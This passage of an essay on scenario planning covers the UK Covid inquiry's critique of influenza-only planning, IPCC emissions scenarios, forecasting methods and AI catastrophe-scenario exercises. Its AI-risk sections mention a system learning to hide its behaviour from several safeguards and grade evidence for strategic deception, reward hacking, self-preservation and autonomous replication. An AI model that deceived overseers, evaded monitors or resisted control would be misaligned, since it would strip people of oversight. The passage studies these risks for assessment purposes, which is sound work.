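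Part of this defence is sound. Experts throughout the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Each new scenario also takes up officials' time. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, said that nobody could keep a specific response ready for every possible event, and that generic capabilities mattered more.

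But the gap Hallett identified was narrower than the one Hammond defended. Planners could have filled it with one more scenario, for a new respiratory virus that spread like influenza but had no vaccine or drug. Hammond's alternative also depended on officials having capabilities they could adapt, and in 2020 they had no large tracing system.

### Would another scenario have been enough?

It is tempting to conclude that Britain would have been ready if somebody had written a coronavirus scenario. However, Hallett found four other major flaws in the way the government assessed risk:

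- Planners concentrated on dealing with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.
- They paid too little attention to how one emergency can cause another, or how the response can do harm of its own.
- They neglected long-term risks and the people most vulnerable to them, including those in poor health or poverty.
- They did not connect the assessment closely enough with what the country could actually do.

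Planning to cope with a disaster rather than prevent one may have mattered more than the choice of disease. Hancock told the inquiry that it was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had been in charge of the department for eighteen months before the pandemic, so he had a reason to blame a policy he had inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said that he "half" agreed. Whitty thought too little effort had gone into stopping a pandemic, but that it was still sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

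The neglect of prevention also affected every kind of risk, not just disease, so a shortage of pandemic scenarios can't explain it. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clear up after them, but inconsistently to decide how to prevent them. He repeated the point to the Cabinet Office twice in 2014. In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment agreed that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but said it should not make the document less agile.

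Under the government's method, one more scenario might have changed little. If officials had added a coronavirus pandemic with 400,000 deaths, they would still have prepared for 820,000, with the same plans for mortuaries, because they planned for the worst figure across all the risks. The new scenario would have helped only if someone had asked what could stop the virus. If officials had asked that about influenza, they might have thought of large-scale testing and tracing without a second scenario.

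Preparations sometimes fell short even when the advice was good. According to a New Statesman report on a leaked copy, the 2019 assessment urged ministers to stockpile protective equipment and plan for disease surveillance and contact tracing. It also warned that pandemics much worse than the reasonable worst case were possible.

John Edmunds, who models epidemics at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, blamed the neglect of prevention on the influenza scenario itself, because it left out almost everything that might reduce the death toll. Planners who take 820,000 deaths as given are likely to spend their time on coping with them. On this view, planners needed a scenario in which the government acts. Such a scenario might also have exposed the economic cost of acting. British output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and nobody had assessed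 that risk beforehand.

Lord Sedwill, who was cabinet secretary in early 2020, said the government acted slowly because it concentrated on whether the worst case would happen and gave too little thought to what was likely to happen (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). Ministers needed a forecast to solve that problem, not more scenarios.

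The reliance on influenza was therefore a cause of Britain's poor preparation, but probably not the largest one. Hallett says that some of the human and financial harm might have been avoided if the country had been better prepared and more resilient, but she does not say how much of that harm a wider set of scenarios would have prevented.

### What the government has changed

The government rewrote the pandemic scenario before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported. The government's 2022 assessment, which the inquiry released in part, describes an unmitigated pandemic with a high attack rate and does not assume a route of transmission. The Cabinet Office has since said that its planning figures still assume a respiratory disease, the most likely kind, but that it also prepares for diseases spread by blood and sex, by touch, by food and water, or by insects such as mosquitoes.

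The generic scenario corrects the fixation on influenza, but it is still only one scenario. It is also less useful for working out what planners would need, because a disease spread by mosquitoes requires different equipment from one spread by coughing. Like the influenza scenario, it assumes no mitigation, an assumption that Edmunds blamed for the neglect of prevention.

Hallett recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios altogether. In its January reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rely on one scenario alone, and said that its guidance already required departments to consider several. It promised to make the variations more prominent, but kept the reasonable worst case as "the appropriate benchmark for developing generic response capabilities". It also said that by 2026 it would try out the Academy's idea of an assessment based on preparedness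 instead of likelihood.

In an update that July, the UK Government reported that work on this pilot had begun with the Academy. It also announced that a review of the whole method would start in late 2025 and look at how to present additional scenarios.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, dealt with how ministers made decisions during the pandemic. The inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* lists 19 proposals from that report, none of which is to use multiple scenarios. Some refer back to Hallett's earlier recommendation of a national strategy covering a wide range of scenarios for each type of emergency. Ministers had already rejected a single strategy for the whole United Kingdom as unwieldy.

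As of July 2026, officials still wrote one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). A review is considering "multiple risk-scenarios", and any changes will take effect from 2027. The government has made more progress in testing its plans. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and it used the initial findings in a new pandemic strategy in March 2026.

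The time horizon is now longer for some risks. In 2019 a risk needed a credible chance of happening within two years. Officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years and deliberate attacks over two, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A pandemic with a 3% chance each year has a 6% chance over two years and a 14% chance over five, so the longer horizon alone can make a risk look more than twice as likely. The guide puts the chance of a pandemic at 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1% to 6% a year, which is consistent with the 3% in Hancock's briefing.

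The minimum probability for a reasonable worst case is less clear than it was. The guide excludes "highly unlikely extremes", but its account of the method gives no figure. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%. If the old minimum of 1 in 20,000 over five years still applies, risks at the top of that band are 40 times as likely as those at the bottom.

In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which is responsible for protecting the public from infectious disease, published its first comparison of threats to health. The Clinical Services Journal's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness* reports that it includes the previously missing scenario of a pandemic caused by a novel coronavirus. The January 2025 response had said that the agency would also use scenarios in which the government acts against the disease, which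 would address the criticism about prevention too.

GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25%, while the register, published a month later, puts the chance of a pandemic at 5–25%. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same events. If they do, the discrepancy supports the Academy's view that likelihood is a poor basis for deciding what to prepare for.

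## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

When two official documents disagree about the chance of a pandemic, assessors may want to describe the pandemic without giving a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took a similar approach in 2000, when it published 40 scenarios of twenty-first-century greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. Researchers have argued about that decision ever since, and their arguments show a good deal about how readers use scenarios that lack probabilities.

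### The argument of 2001

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* describes scenarios as images of the future that are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Modelling teams built the report's scenarios with six computer models and four storylines. The storylines differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and whether people cared more about economic growth or about social and environmental goals.

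The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that officials need probabilities to judge the risks of climate change. If experts didn't provide them, he thought, officials would make up their own, and even an expert's subjective estimate would be better. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) recall his example of a meteorite in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*. In his view, telling policymakers that a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they also hear how likely it is.

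That July, two members of the team behind the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that scientists should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They thought social systems were fundamentally different from natural ones. Scientists can estimate the chance of a flood from a river's past floods, but they have no past cases from which to estimate the chance that humanity will give up coal. According to van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, Schneider answered that scientists often have to estimate probabilities for natural systems they cannot measure, too.

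Schneider's answer deals with the lack of frequencies, but human choice raises another difficulty because people react to forecasts. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) considered these reactions largely impossible to predict. They concluded that the usefulness of probabilities depends heavily on who is deciding what, and over what period. Probabilities are useful to an engineer designing a sea wall, who can't change global emissions, but governments negotiating an emissions treaty have less use for a forecast of their own decisions.

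In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), Robert Lempert of RAND, Nakicenovic and two colleagues developed the case against probabilities further. They warned that people tend to treat any probability distribution as a true measure of what will happen, even if it only summarises guesses. They also doubted that official numbers would replace politically convenient ones, since decision-makers are most inclined to believe experts whose estimates fit their own values. They recommended robust planning instead, but accepted that ordinary forecasts are probably more useful when science can define the limits of a problem, or when there are few ways to hedge.

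A published probability can look more reliable than it is, a problem known as false precision, but without one, readers may rely on unstated probabilities that they have never examined.

### How readers filled the gap

Schneider's prediction came true within weeks. The IPCC had projected warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, and in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Wigley and Raper estimated how likely different amounts of warming were. They quoted the IPCC's statement that no scenario was the most likely, and "therefore" treated all 35 scenarios as equally likely. From 109,375 simulations, they estimated a 0.6% chance of warming above 5.8°C and a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C.

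Equal probabilities don't follow from the IPCC's statement. Being unable to say which of 35 scenarios is most likely doesn't mean that each has a 1 in 35 chance. Equal probabilities also make the result depend on how many scenarios the modellers happened to write at each level of emissions, as with the ministry that wrote ten versions of influenza. Wigley and Raper said that their assumption needed further investigation, but a reader who saw only the 0.6% figure would not have known how much it depended on that assumption.

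The later scenario RCP8.5, which assumed very heavy use of fossil fuels and no climate policy, caused more trouble because many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". Schneider, in *The worst-case scenario*, had used the same phrase for the most fossil-intensive scenario of the 2000 set. Calling a scenario "business as usual" treats it as the reference case and suggests that the world is heading there. In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading, and that the world was more likely to warm by about 3°C than by the higher figures people associated with RCP8.5.

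The replies disagreed about what was wrong. In *BAU wow wow*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the label, as the IPCC had already suggested, but didn't think that would change much of substance. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, Mann (2020) pointed out that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument. This fits Lempert and Nakicenovic's warning that people choose the odds that suit them. A reply by researchers in New Zealand, the Netherlands and the United States rejected the proposed remedy in its title, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020).

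*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended RCP8.5, reporting that total emissions so far were within 1% of the scenario and that it remained the best match until mid-century under current and stated policies. Critics answered that two lower scenarios from a newer set fitted near-term emissions much better than RCP8.5's successor did. A close match over the first few years is weak evidence about 2100, because scenarios that end far apart usually start close together.

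### "Plausible" as a probability without a number

In April 2026, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the newest set of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. The seven scenarios range from rapid cuts in emissions to a rollback of existing climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues no longer think SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is plausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have been lower than the scenario assumed.

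The seven scenarios have no probabilities attached, since these would require subjective judgements on which researchers disagree. But a scenario counts as plausible only if its likelihood is not negligible, which sets a minimum probability without stating it. One reader might treat anything below 5% as negligible and another anything below 0.1%. The highest and lowest scenarios are designed to be as extreme as is plausible, and readers are expected to consider them less likely than the ones in between. This at least discourages readers from giving all seven the same weight.

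Their judgements of plausibility also assume that climate change does not damage the economy, a convention that lets other researchers calculate the damage later. This assumption matters most for the high scenario, which is less likely than it looks if severe warming would shrink the economy and therefore its emissions.

Dropping the old scenario led the American president to misread it as a failed forecast. He announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" In *On the death of RCP8.5*, republished by Skeptical Science, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) warned against the opposite mistake of giving climate policy too much credit. Expected warming in 2100 is about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5, but only about 0.7°C lower than the average of roughly 3.5°C across published baselines without new policy. They think the smaller figure is the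 fairer measure of progress, though they admit that nobody knows where in that range the world was heading. But averaging published baselines also involves choosing weights, much as Wigley and Raper did.

The new set allows for probabilities only in the warming that follows from an assumed emissions path, for which modellers can estimate a distribution. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the models, says in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, although the central estimate for the highest scenario is below 3.5°C. Several methods extend this idea by giving probabilities to some parts of a scenario and leaving others as assumptions.

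### Probabilities inside a story

An analyst must define what would count as a scenario coming true before giving it a probability. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives the example of a scenario that specifies the price of electricity in every future year. The real price will almost certainly not follow that exact path, so asking for the path's probability makes little sense. Dividing 100% among four scenarios also makes little sense if something else could happen instead. Analysts can partly solve this by replacing exact paths with ranges that cover every outcome, such as low, medium and high prices.

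Ho and colleagues divided the possible emissions of 2100 into six ranges and asked climate experts to compare all 15 pairs. For each pair, the experts said which range was more likely and by how much, assuming that current trends continued and climate policy stayed mild. In one version of the survey, for example, they compared 60 to 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year with more than 120 billion. The researchers then calculated the probabilities that best fitted the answers. Probabilities calculated this way always add up to 100%, unlike those given by the forecasters Tetlock called foxes.

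The experts did not consider all levels of emissions equally likely. Half of the 38 whose answers the researchers used put their median below about 54 billion tonnes, and half put it above. They disagreed widely, so an average would have hidden much of the uncertainty. Their answers were also not independent of the published scenarios. About two thirds of the participants who gave their background had worked on modelling those scenarios, and every page of the survey showed a chart of them.

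In 2008 van Vuuren and colleagues used probabilities within each storyline but assigned none to the storylines themselves. They argued that world economic growth is hard to predict, but easier if one first assumes that globalisation continues quickly. They chose ranges for uncertain inputs, such as population growth and oil resources, to suit each storyline, and ran an energy model 750 times with random draws from those ranges. Without climate policy, modelled emissions over the century totalled 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon.

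Analysts reduce false precision by giving numbers only where they think they know enough. But readers who want one overall answer still have to weigh the storylines against each other, and many will probably weigh them equally without noticing.

### Asking how the odds change under each policy

A conditional forecast treats a decision as an assumption. Forecasters might estimate the chance of 100,000 deaths if ministers close schools and the chance if they don't, without having to predict what ministers will choose. This avoids part of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection. Ho and colleagues likewise asked experts about emissions under current trends and under a policy scenario.

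The wording of such questions needs care. Suppose a new virus has a 20% chance of being severe, and that closing schools would halve the chance of 100,000 deaths whether it is severe or mild. (The figures are invented.)

| | Severe virus | Mild virus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that ministers close schools | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of 100,000 deaths if schools close | 40% | 1% |
| Chance of 100,000 deaths if schools stay open | 80% | 2% |

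A forecaster who knows all this should put the chance of 100,000 deaths at 28% if ministers close schools and 4% if they don't. Closure looks harmful in these forecasts only because ministers mostly close schools when the virus is severe. To learn what the policy would achieve, the ministry should ask how likely 100,000 deaths would be under each choice if ministers decided by tossing a coin. The answers would be 8.8% with schools closed and 17.6% with them open, correctly showing that closure halves the risk.

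Conditional forecasts state probabilities explicitly, but they are hard to check. If ministers close schools, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened had the schools stayed open, so only the forecasts that assumed closure can be scored. A forecaster who is consistently right about the policies governments adopt could therefore be wrong about the alternatives without anyone knowing.

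### Clusters of short-range questions

Scoblic and Tetlock wanted to use forecasters' skill over short periods to learn about distant futures. In their 2020 proposal, as in the later procedure from RAND and Metaculus, planners turn each scenario into questions for forecasters about events that would show, within months or a few years, whether the world is moving towards that scenario. No single answer is supposed to settle this, so planners should choose a varied set of questions and look at the overall pattern.

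Imagine that a ministry is considering two futures. In one, a bird flu virus adapts to people within ten years. In the other, it remains an animal disease. The ministry's scientists think there is a 60% chance of outbreaks on pig farms by next December if the virus is on the way to adapting, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If a is the first figure, b is the second, and q is the forecasters' probability of outbreaks, then

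chance of the adapting future = (q − b) / (a − b)

If pig outbreaks have a 60% chance in the adapting future and a 20% chance otherwise, and the forecasters give them a 40% chance overall, then the adapting future has a chance of (40 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 50%. If the outbreaks then happen, this should rise to 75%. A forecast about next December can therefore be used to estimate the probability of a scenario for the next ten years.

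The result is very sensitive to the scientists' figures. If the chance of outbreaks when the virus isn't adapting were 35% rather than 20%, the same 40% forecast would imply only a 20% chance of the adapting future, rising to 30% if the outbreaks occurred. Anyone can score the forecast about pig farms in December, but the scientists' 60% and 20% are hard to check, so the proposal makes one of the three numbers more reliable and leaves false precision in the other two.

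A ministry could skip the formula and watch which cluster is coming true. It would still be using the same figures implicitly, because an event is evidence for one future only if it is less likely on the way to the others. Recent emissions were a poor test of RCP8.5 for this reason. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect their seven new scenarios to stay fairly close together until 2030, so emissions before then will be of little use in telling which one is approaching. Clusters work best for slow changes that leave early traces, and are of little help with an accidental laboratory leak, which may give no warning.

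### Imagined disasters for underwriters

Question clusters can track only the futures that somebody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main weakness of risk analysis for advanced AI. They propose that some people systematically invent catastrophe scenarios while others estimate their likelihood and cost.

They take as their model an exercise the American government sets for insurers. In 2024 it asked them to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, scattering radioactive caesium over about 10 kilometres. The description included the time, the wind strength and the amount of explosive. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had ever happened.

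Carpenter and colleagues would repeat a similar process for AI:

1. A team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures, and the process starts again.

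The mathematics begins with a standard insurance model. If N catastrophes happen in t years and the i-th causes a loss Zᵢ, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

If catastrophes arrive at a steady rate of λ a year, and the size of each loss doesn't depend on the number of catastrophes, the expected total loss over t years is λt times the average loss. For example, an attack that happens once in 200 years on average and costs £30 billion has an expected loss of £1.5 billion over ten years. An analyst who used only past events would put the loss at zero if no such attack had happened. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. Each round of scenario writing moves some from the first group to the second, where underwriters can price them.

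The procedure makes most probabilities explicit, but it may produce a lot of false precision. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to estimate only what the bomb's damage would cost, so the exercise is a precedent for estimating damage but not likelihood. Underwriters who sell a policy also have a reason to be careful, because they lose money if they set the price too low. Carpenter and colleagues don't intend their process mainly as a way to sell insurance, so underwriters might have much less at stake in it.

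Detailed stories may also lead underwriters to overestimate probabilities, because the psychological experiments found that detail usually makes an outcome seem likelier. Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless favour "thick" stories, rich in causes and safeguards, and expect structured stories to restrain excessive pessimism. This is possible, since an underwriter who reads every step may notice one that couldn't happen. Keeping writers and underwriters apart doesn't remove the effect of detail, because the underwriters still read the stories. One precaution would be to give half of them only a one-sentence description of the outcome and compare the two sets of estimates. Support for the proposal so far comes from a mathematical model, and a trial with real underwriters is the obvious next test.

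### Combining steps in AI risk models

Touzet and colleagues also want to link scenarios to estimates, but within a single model. Analysts would set out each step from an AI system's dangerous ability to the final harm, then estimate the steps from test results, past incidents and the judgement of experts whose calibration has been checked. They would combine these estimates and report the uncertainty in the result. One arrangement Touzet and colleagues suggest is for AI developers to do this work, independent experts to audit it, and regulators to compare the result with a limit they set in advance.

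They complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the steps depend on each other. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster only if three safeguards fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But suppose that 2 percentage points of each 10% come from one shared cause, such as the system having learned to hide its behaviour from all three. The chance that all three fail is then about 2.1%, roughly twenty times higher. If the regulator's limit is 1%, the assumption about shared causes decides whether the company may release the system. (These figures are invented too.)

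Writing out every step lets an auditor see most of the assumed probabilities. False precision is harder to avoid, since a company that wants to release its product has a reason to prefer the estimate of 0.1%. Touzet and colleagues guard against this mainly by not relying on probabilities alone. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely an accident seems. They concede that AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees of this kind, because nobody understands the inner workings of AI models well enough.

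### Grading the evidence instead of the risk

Some researchers grade the evidence for a danger instead of estimating its probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could let an AI system escape human control. Three members of the research team judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed any of these tests counted as "speculative". One with mostly minor problems made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its findings, and one with mostly good marks would have made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

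| Property | Grade |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task, and goal misgeneralisation means pursuing the wrong goal in new situations. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. All the evidence is about models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grades are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

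Uuk and colleagues say that the grades are not probabilities, and they have no formal model of how the eight properties would combine. This is sensible, because nobody can multiply verbal grades such as "weakly plausible" and "speculative". Uuk and colleagues still grade loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". Readers can't tell from this grade whether an AI would need all eight properties to escape control or only two or three, which could greatly change the risk.

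The grades avoid false precision about the risk, but they are not very stable. Stricter marking would make the grade for situational awareness "highly implausible", and more generous marking could make it "weakly plausible".

Unstated probabilities are the bigger problem, because readers can take "weakly plausible" to mean "unlikely". Derbyshire's participants made no distinction between plausible and probable values when asked for extremes. Uuk and colleagues warn against treating plausibility as probability. They also point out that researchers may never get strong evidence about the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test would be irresponsible. A real danger could therefore keep a low plausibility grade.

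Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to keep funding better tests, without dismissing the risk of loss of control or taking resources away from dangers with stronger evidence. The grades show where better tests are needed, but to divide a budget between loss of control and, say, cyberattacks, a regulator also has to judge how likely each danger is.

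## How many scenarios to write, and in how much detail

A regulator can judge how likely a danger is only if it is on the list of scenarios. Longer lists miss fewer dangers, but every scenario takes time to write, read and prepare for, so a team that wants more scenarios usually has to describe each in less detail. Analysts who work with computer simulations can measure a similar trade-off exactly, and their measures also help in thinking about written scenarios.

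### Coverage and density

In 2010 Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described scenario discovery, a method for finding what a plan's failures have in common. In the flood-wall example, it would reveal that a high wall fails mainly when the city neglects it. *Scenario discovery*, an online guide from Uncertain Futures, describes the procedure. Analysts simulate the plan under many combinations of assumptions and choose a threshold that separates bad results from acceptable ones. An algorithm then searches for a short description of the conditions that produce the bad results.

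A "scenario" in this method is a region of possible futures, not a story. For a pandemic plan, it might be every future in which the virus spreads before symptoms appear and a vaccine takes more than a year. Two measures describe how good the region is:

- coverage = bad futures in the region / all bad futures
- density = bad futures in the region / all futures in the region

Machine-learning researchers call the same two quantities recall and precision. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) adds a third measure, interpretability, which falls as the description includes more regions or conditions. Improving one of the three usually makes another worse.

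Suppose a health ministry simulates its plan in 1,000 futures, and the plan fails badly in 100 of them. Its analysts could describe the danger narrowly or widely:

| Region | Futures | Bad futures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| Wide | 200 | 90 | 90% | 45% |
| Everything | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |

If the ministry makes extra preparations whenever the narrow region's conditions hold, it will be unprepared in 40 bad futures and will prepare needlessly in 20 harmless ones. With the wide region, it will be unprepared in only 10 but prepare needlessly in 110.

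The better choice depends on how the cost of preparing compares with the damage. If the futures are equally likely and preparation prevents all the damage, moving from the narrow region to the wide one is worthwhile when the damage is more than four times the cost, because the move adds 120 futures, 30 of them bad. Preparing in every future would add another 800, only 10 of them bad, so it would be worthwhile only if the damage were more than 80 times the cost. Stockpiling masks might meet that higher threshold, but closing every school probably wouldn't.

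### What happened with real data

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to a free software package, repeats the analysis in Bryant and Lempert's article. Their data contain 882 simulated futures for bioenergy, including 89 of the kind they wanted to explain. The guide uses two algorithms, PRIM and CART. PRIM starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a slice that contains few of the 89. With each removal, density rises and coverage falls, and the analyst decides where to stop. CART keeps splitting the futures in two, like a decision tree, and ends with eight regions. The last two rows below combine the best of these regions.

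| Description | Futures | Cases of interest | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM, six conditions | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| PRIM, four conditions | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| PRIM, three conditions | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| CART, best region | 84 | 54 | 61% | 64% |
| CART, best two regions | 130 | 74 | 83% | 57% |
| CART, best three regions | 174 | 84 | 94% | 48% |

The six-condition description produces no false positives, but it misses almost half of the cases. The three-condition version is much easier to remember: plant material is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive, and demand barely falls when prices rise. A fourth condition, on the cost of one type of biofuel, appeared in nine out of ten repeats of the analysis on resampled data. But another test suggested a 16% probability that the algorithm had included it by chance, so the guide drops it. Dropping it lowers density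 by five percentage points and leaves coverage almost unchanged.

In the CART rows, 64% of the futures in the best region are cases of interest, compared with 43% in the second region and 23% in the third. The other 708 futures contain only five cases of interest, so a fourth scenario would add very little.

Nobody can calculate coverage like this for a set of written scenarios, because nobody has a complete list of possible catastrophes. Even the 94% refers only to failures the model can produce. But written scenarios involve the same trade-off, since every extra detail excludes some futures. If a scenario includes five independent details, each true in half of all bad futures, it matches only one bad future in 32.

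### Too many combinations to write

Writers could try to get full coverage by turning the main uncertainties into questions and writing a scenario for every combination of answers. Mengesha and colleagues asked three yes-or-no questions about each class of AI threat, which gave only eight combinations. Ten such questions would give 1,024, and a team writing one scenario a week would need almost 20 years to finish.

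The number of cases grows just as quickly when analysts classify risks instead of telling stories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks on seven dimensions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether it comes from people, AI or both. Six dimensions have two categories and one has three, which makes 192 combinations. Chin examines six risks. Some fit more than one combination because Chin leaves certain dimensions open, but most combinations still have no worked example. Many of those may be harmless or impossible, so the gaps don't mean that Chin has missed a large share of the danger, but somebody has to decide which combinations can be ruled out.

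### Cutting 512 combinations to five scenarios

Morphological analysis is a systematic way to make that decision. Analysts list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values, form every combination, and discard the ones that contradict themselves or don't seem useful. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used it to plan five scenarios for advanced AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents the resulting stories.

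The team began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine. It set aside those that were mainly causes of the nine, such as a global recession, or mainly results of them, such as job losses. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, had agreed on binding limits on AI development.

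Nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team looked for pairs or triplets of answers that it could rule out together, which is much quicker than judging each combination separately. For example, it excluded a state-backed race between America and China in a world where AI cannot automate AI research. That rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The Centre lists four such rules, which together leave 210 combinations.

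The team then grouped what remained into about ten storylines, so much of the reduction depended on its judgment of which futures were similar and which mattered to policymakers. Other analysts could reasonably have chosen different storylines. They might also question the rules, since governments could start racing because they expect AI to automate research, well before it does. The team left out a future in which powerful models are freely downloadable but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy. As with the AI Impacts stories, the share of bad outcomes in the set therefore doesn't show how likely they are. The team considered giving the scenarios probabilities and decided not to.

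Twenty outside experts helped correct the team's choices. The first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers suggested that the rival powers might settle into a long stand-off, so the published scenario has both endings. The team had also set aside a Chinese move against Taiwan as a background cause, but brought it back as an invasion in one of the endings.

Özcan and colleagues place the five scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and how few organisations control the most advanced systems. The chart makes the set easy to remember but does not show most of the nine original questions. The set covered both slow and fast progress in July 2025, but fewer of its scenarios are useful now. In The Plateau, progress stalls by late 2026 and investment dries up, which no longer looks likely after the advances of the past year.

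According to the Centre, the British government used morphological analysis for its five AI scenarios for 2030. Mengesha and colleagues, who checked their own collection against these five, criticise the exercise for exploring what the world might be like without working out what the government would need to do. The criticism is fair if officials stop there, but a small set of broad scenarios can still be a good place to start, because officials can test each proposed measure against all of them.

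### Fifteen scenarios, twelve of them terrorist attacks

A large set of scenarios can still be narrow. In the early 2000s the American government chose 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what police, firefighters and other emergency workers should be able to do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the work and reported that 12 of the 15 were terrorist attacks (GAO, 2005). Four of these involved chemicals and four involved biological agents. The other three scenarios were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

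Officials had left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disasters, along with industrial and transport accidents. They excluded a scenario if the country already had well-tested responses to it, or if it called only for capabilities that another scenario already required. They also said they knew much less about terrorism than about natural disasters, for which they had long records and seasonal patterns. Some state and local officials objected that the set did not seem to reflect the actual risks. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it wanted the smallest number of credible scenarios that would cover everything responders might have to do, and had never meant to rank risks.

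By that standard, the set was broader than it looked. The department turned the scenarios into a list of more than 1,600 tasks, identified about 300 as critical, and grouped those into 36 capabilities. GAO found that 30 of the 36 applied to every kind of emergency. A fire crew, for example, needs many of the same skills after a bombing as after an accidental explosion. The capabilities differed most in prevention, because intelligence can stop an attack but not a hurricane. Twelve of the emergency departments GAO interviewed also named radiological and biological attacks among the events they were least prepared for, which gave officials some reason to concentrate on them.

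Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless think the emphasis on terrorism skewed the list of capabilities. GAO's count suggests the effect on the list was modest. The effect on spending could have been larger, because the department had chosen the scenarios without regard to probability, and GAO could not see how the department would decide which gaps to fill first. State officials already thought federal grants focused too much on terrorism.

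British officials left out scenarios whose consequences were similar to those of another risk, which helped keep a coronavirus pandemic off the list. The American rule was better for planning because it was based on whether two risks required the same capabilities. Influenza and a new coronavirus might both kill hundreds of thousands of people, but large-scale contact tracing could do much more against one than the other.

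Including the right scenario doesn't guarantee a good response. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans seven weeks after GAO's report, and the federal response went badly even though a major hurricane was among the 15 scenarios.

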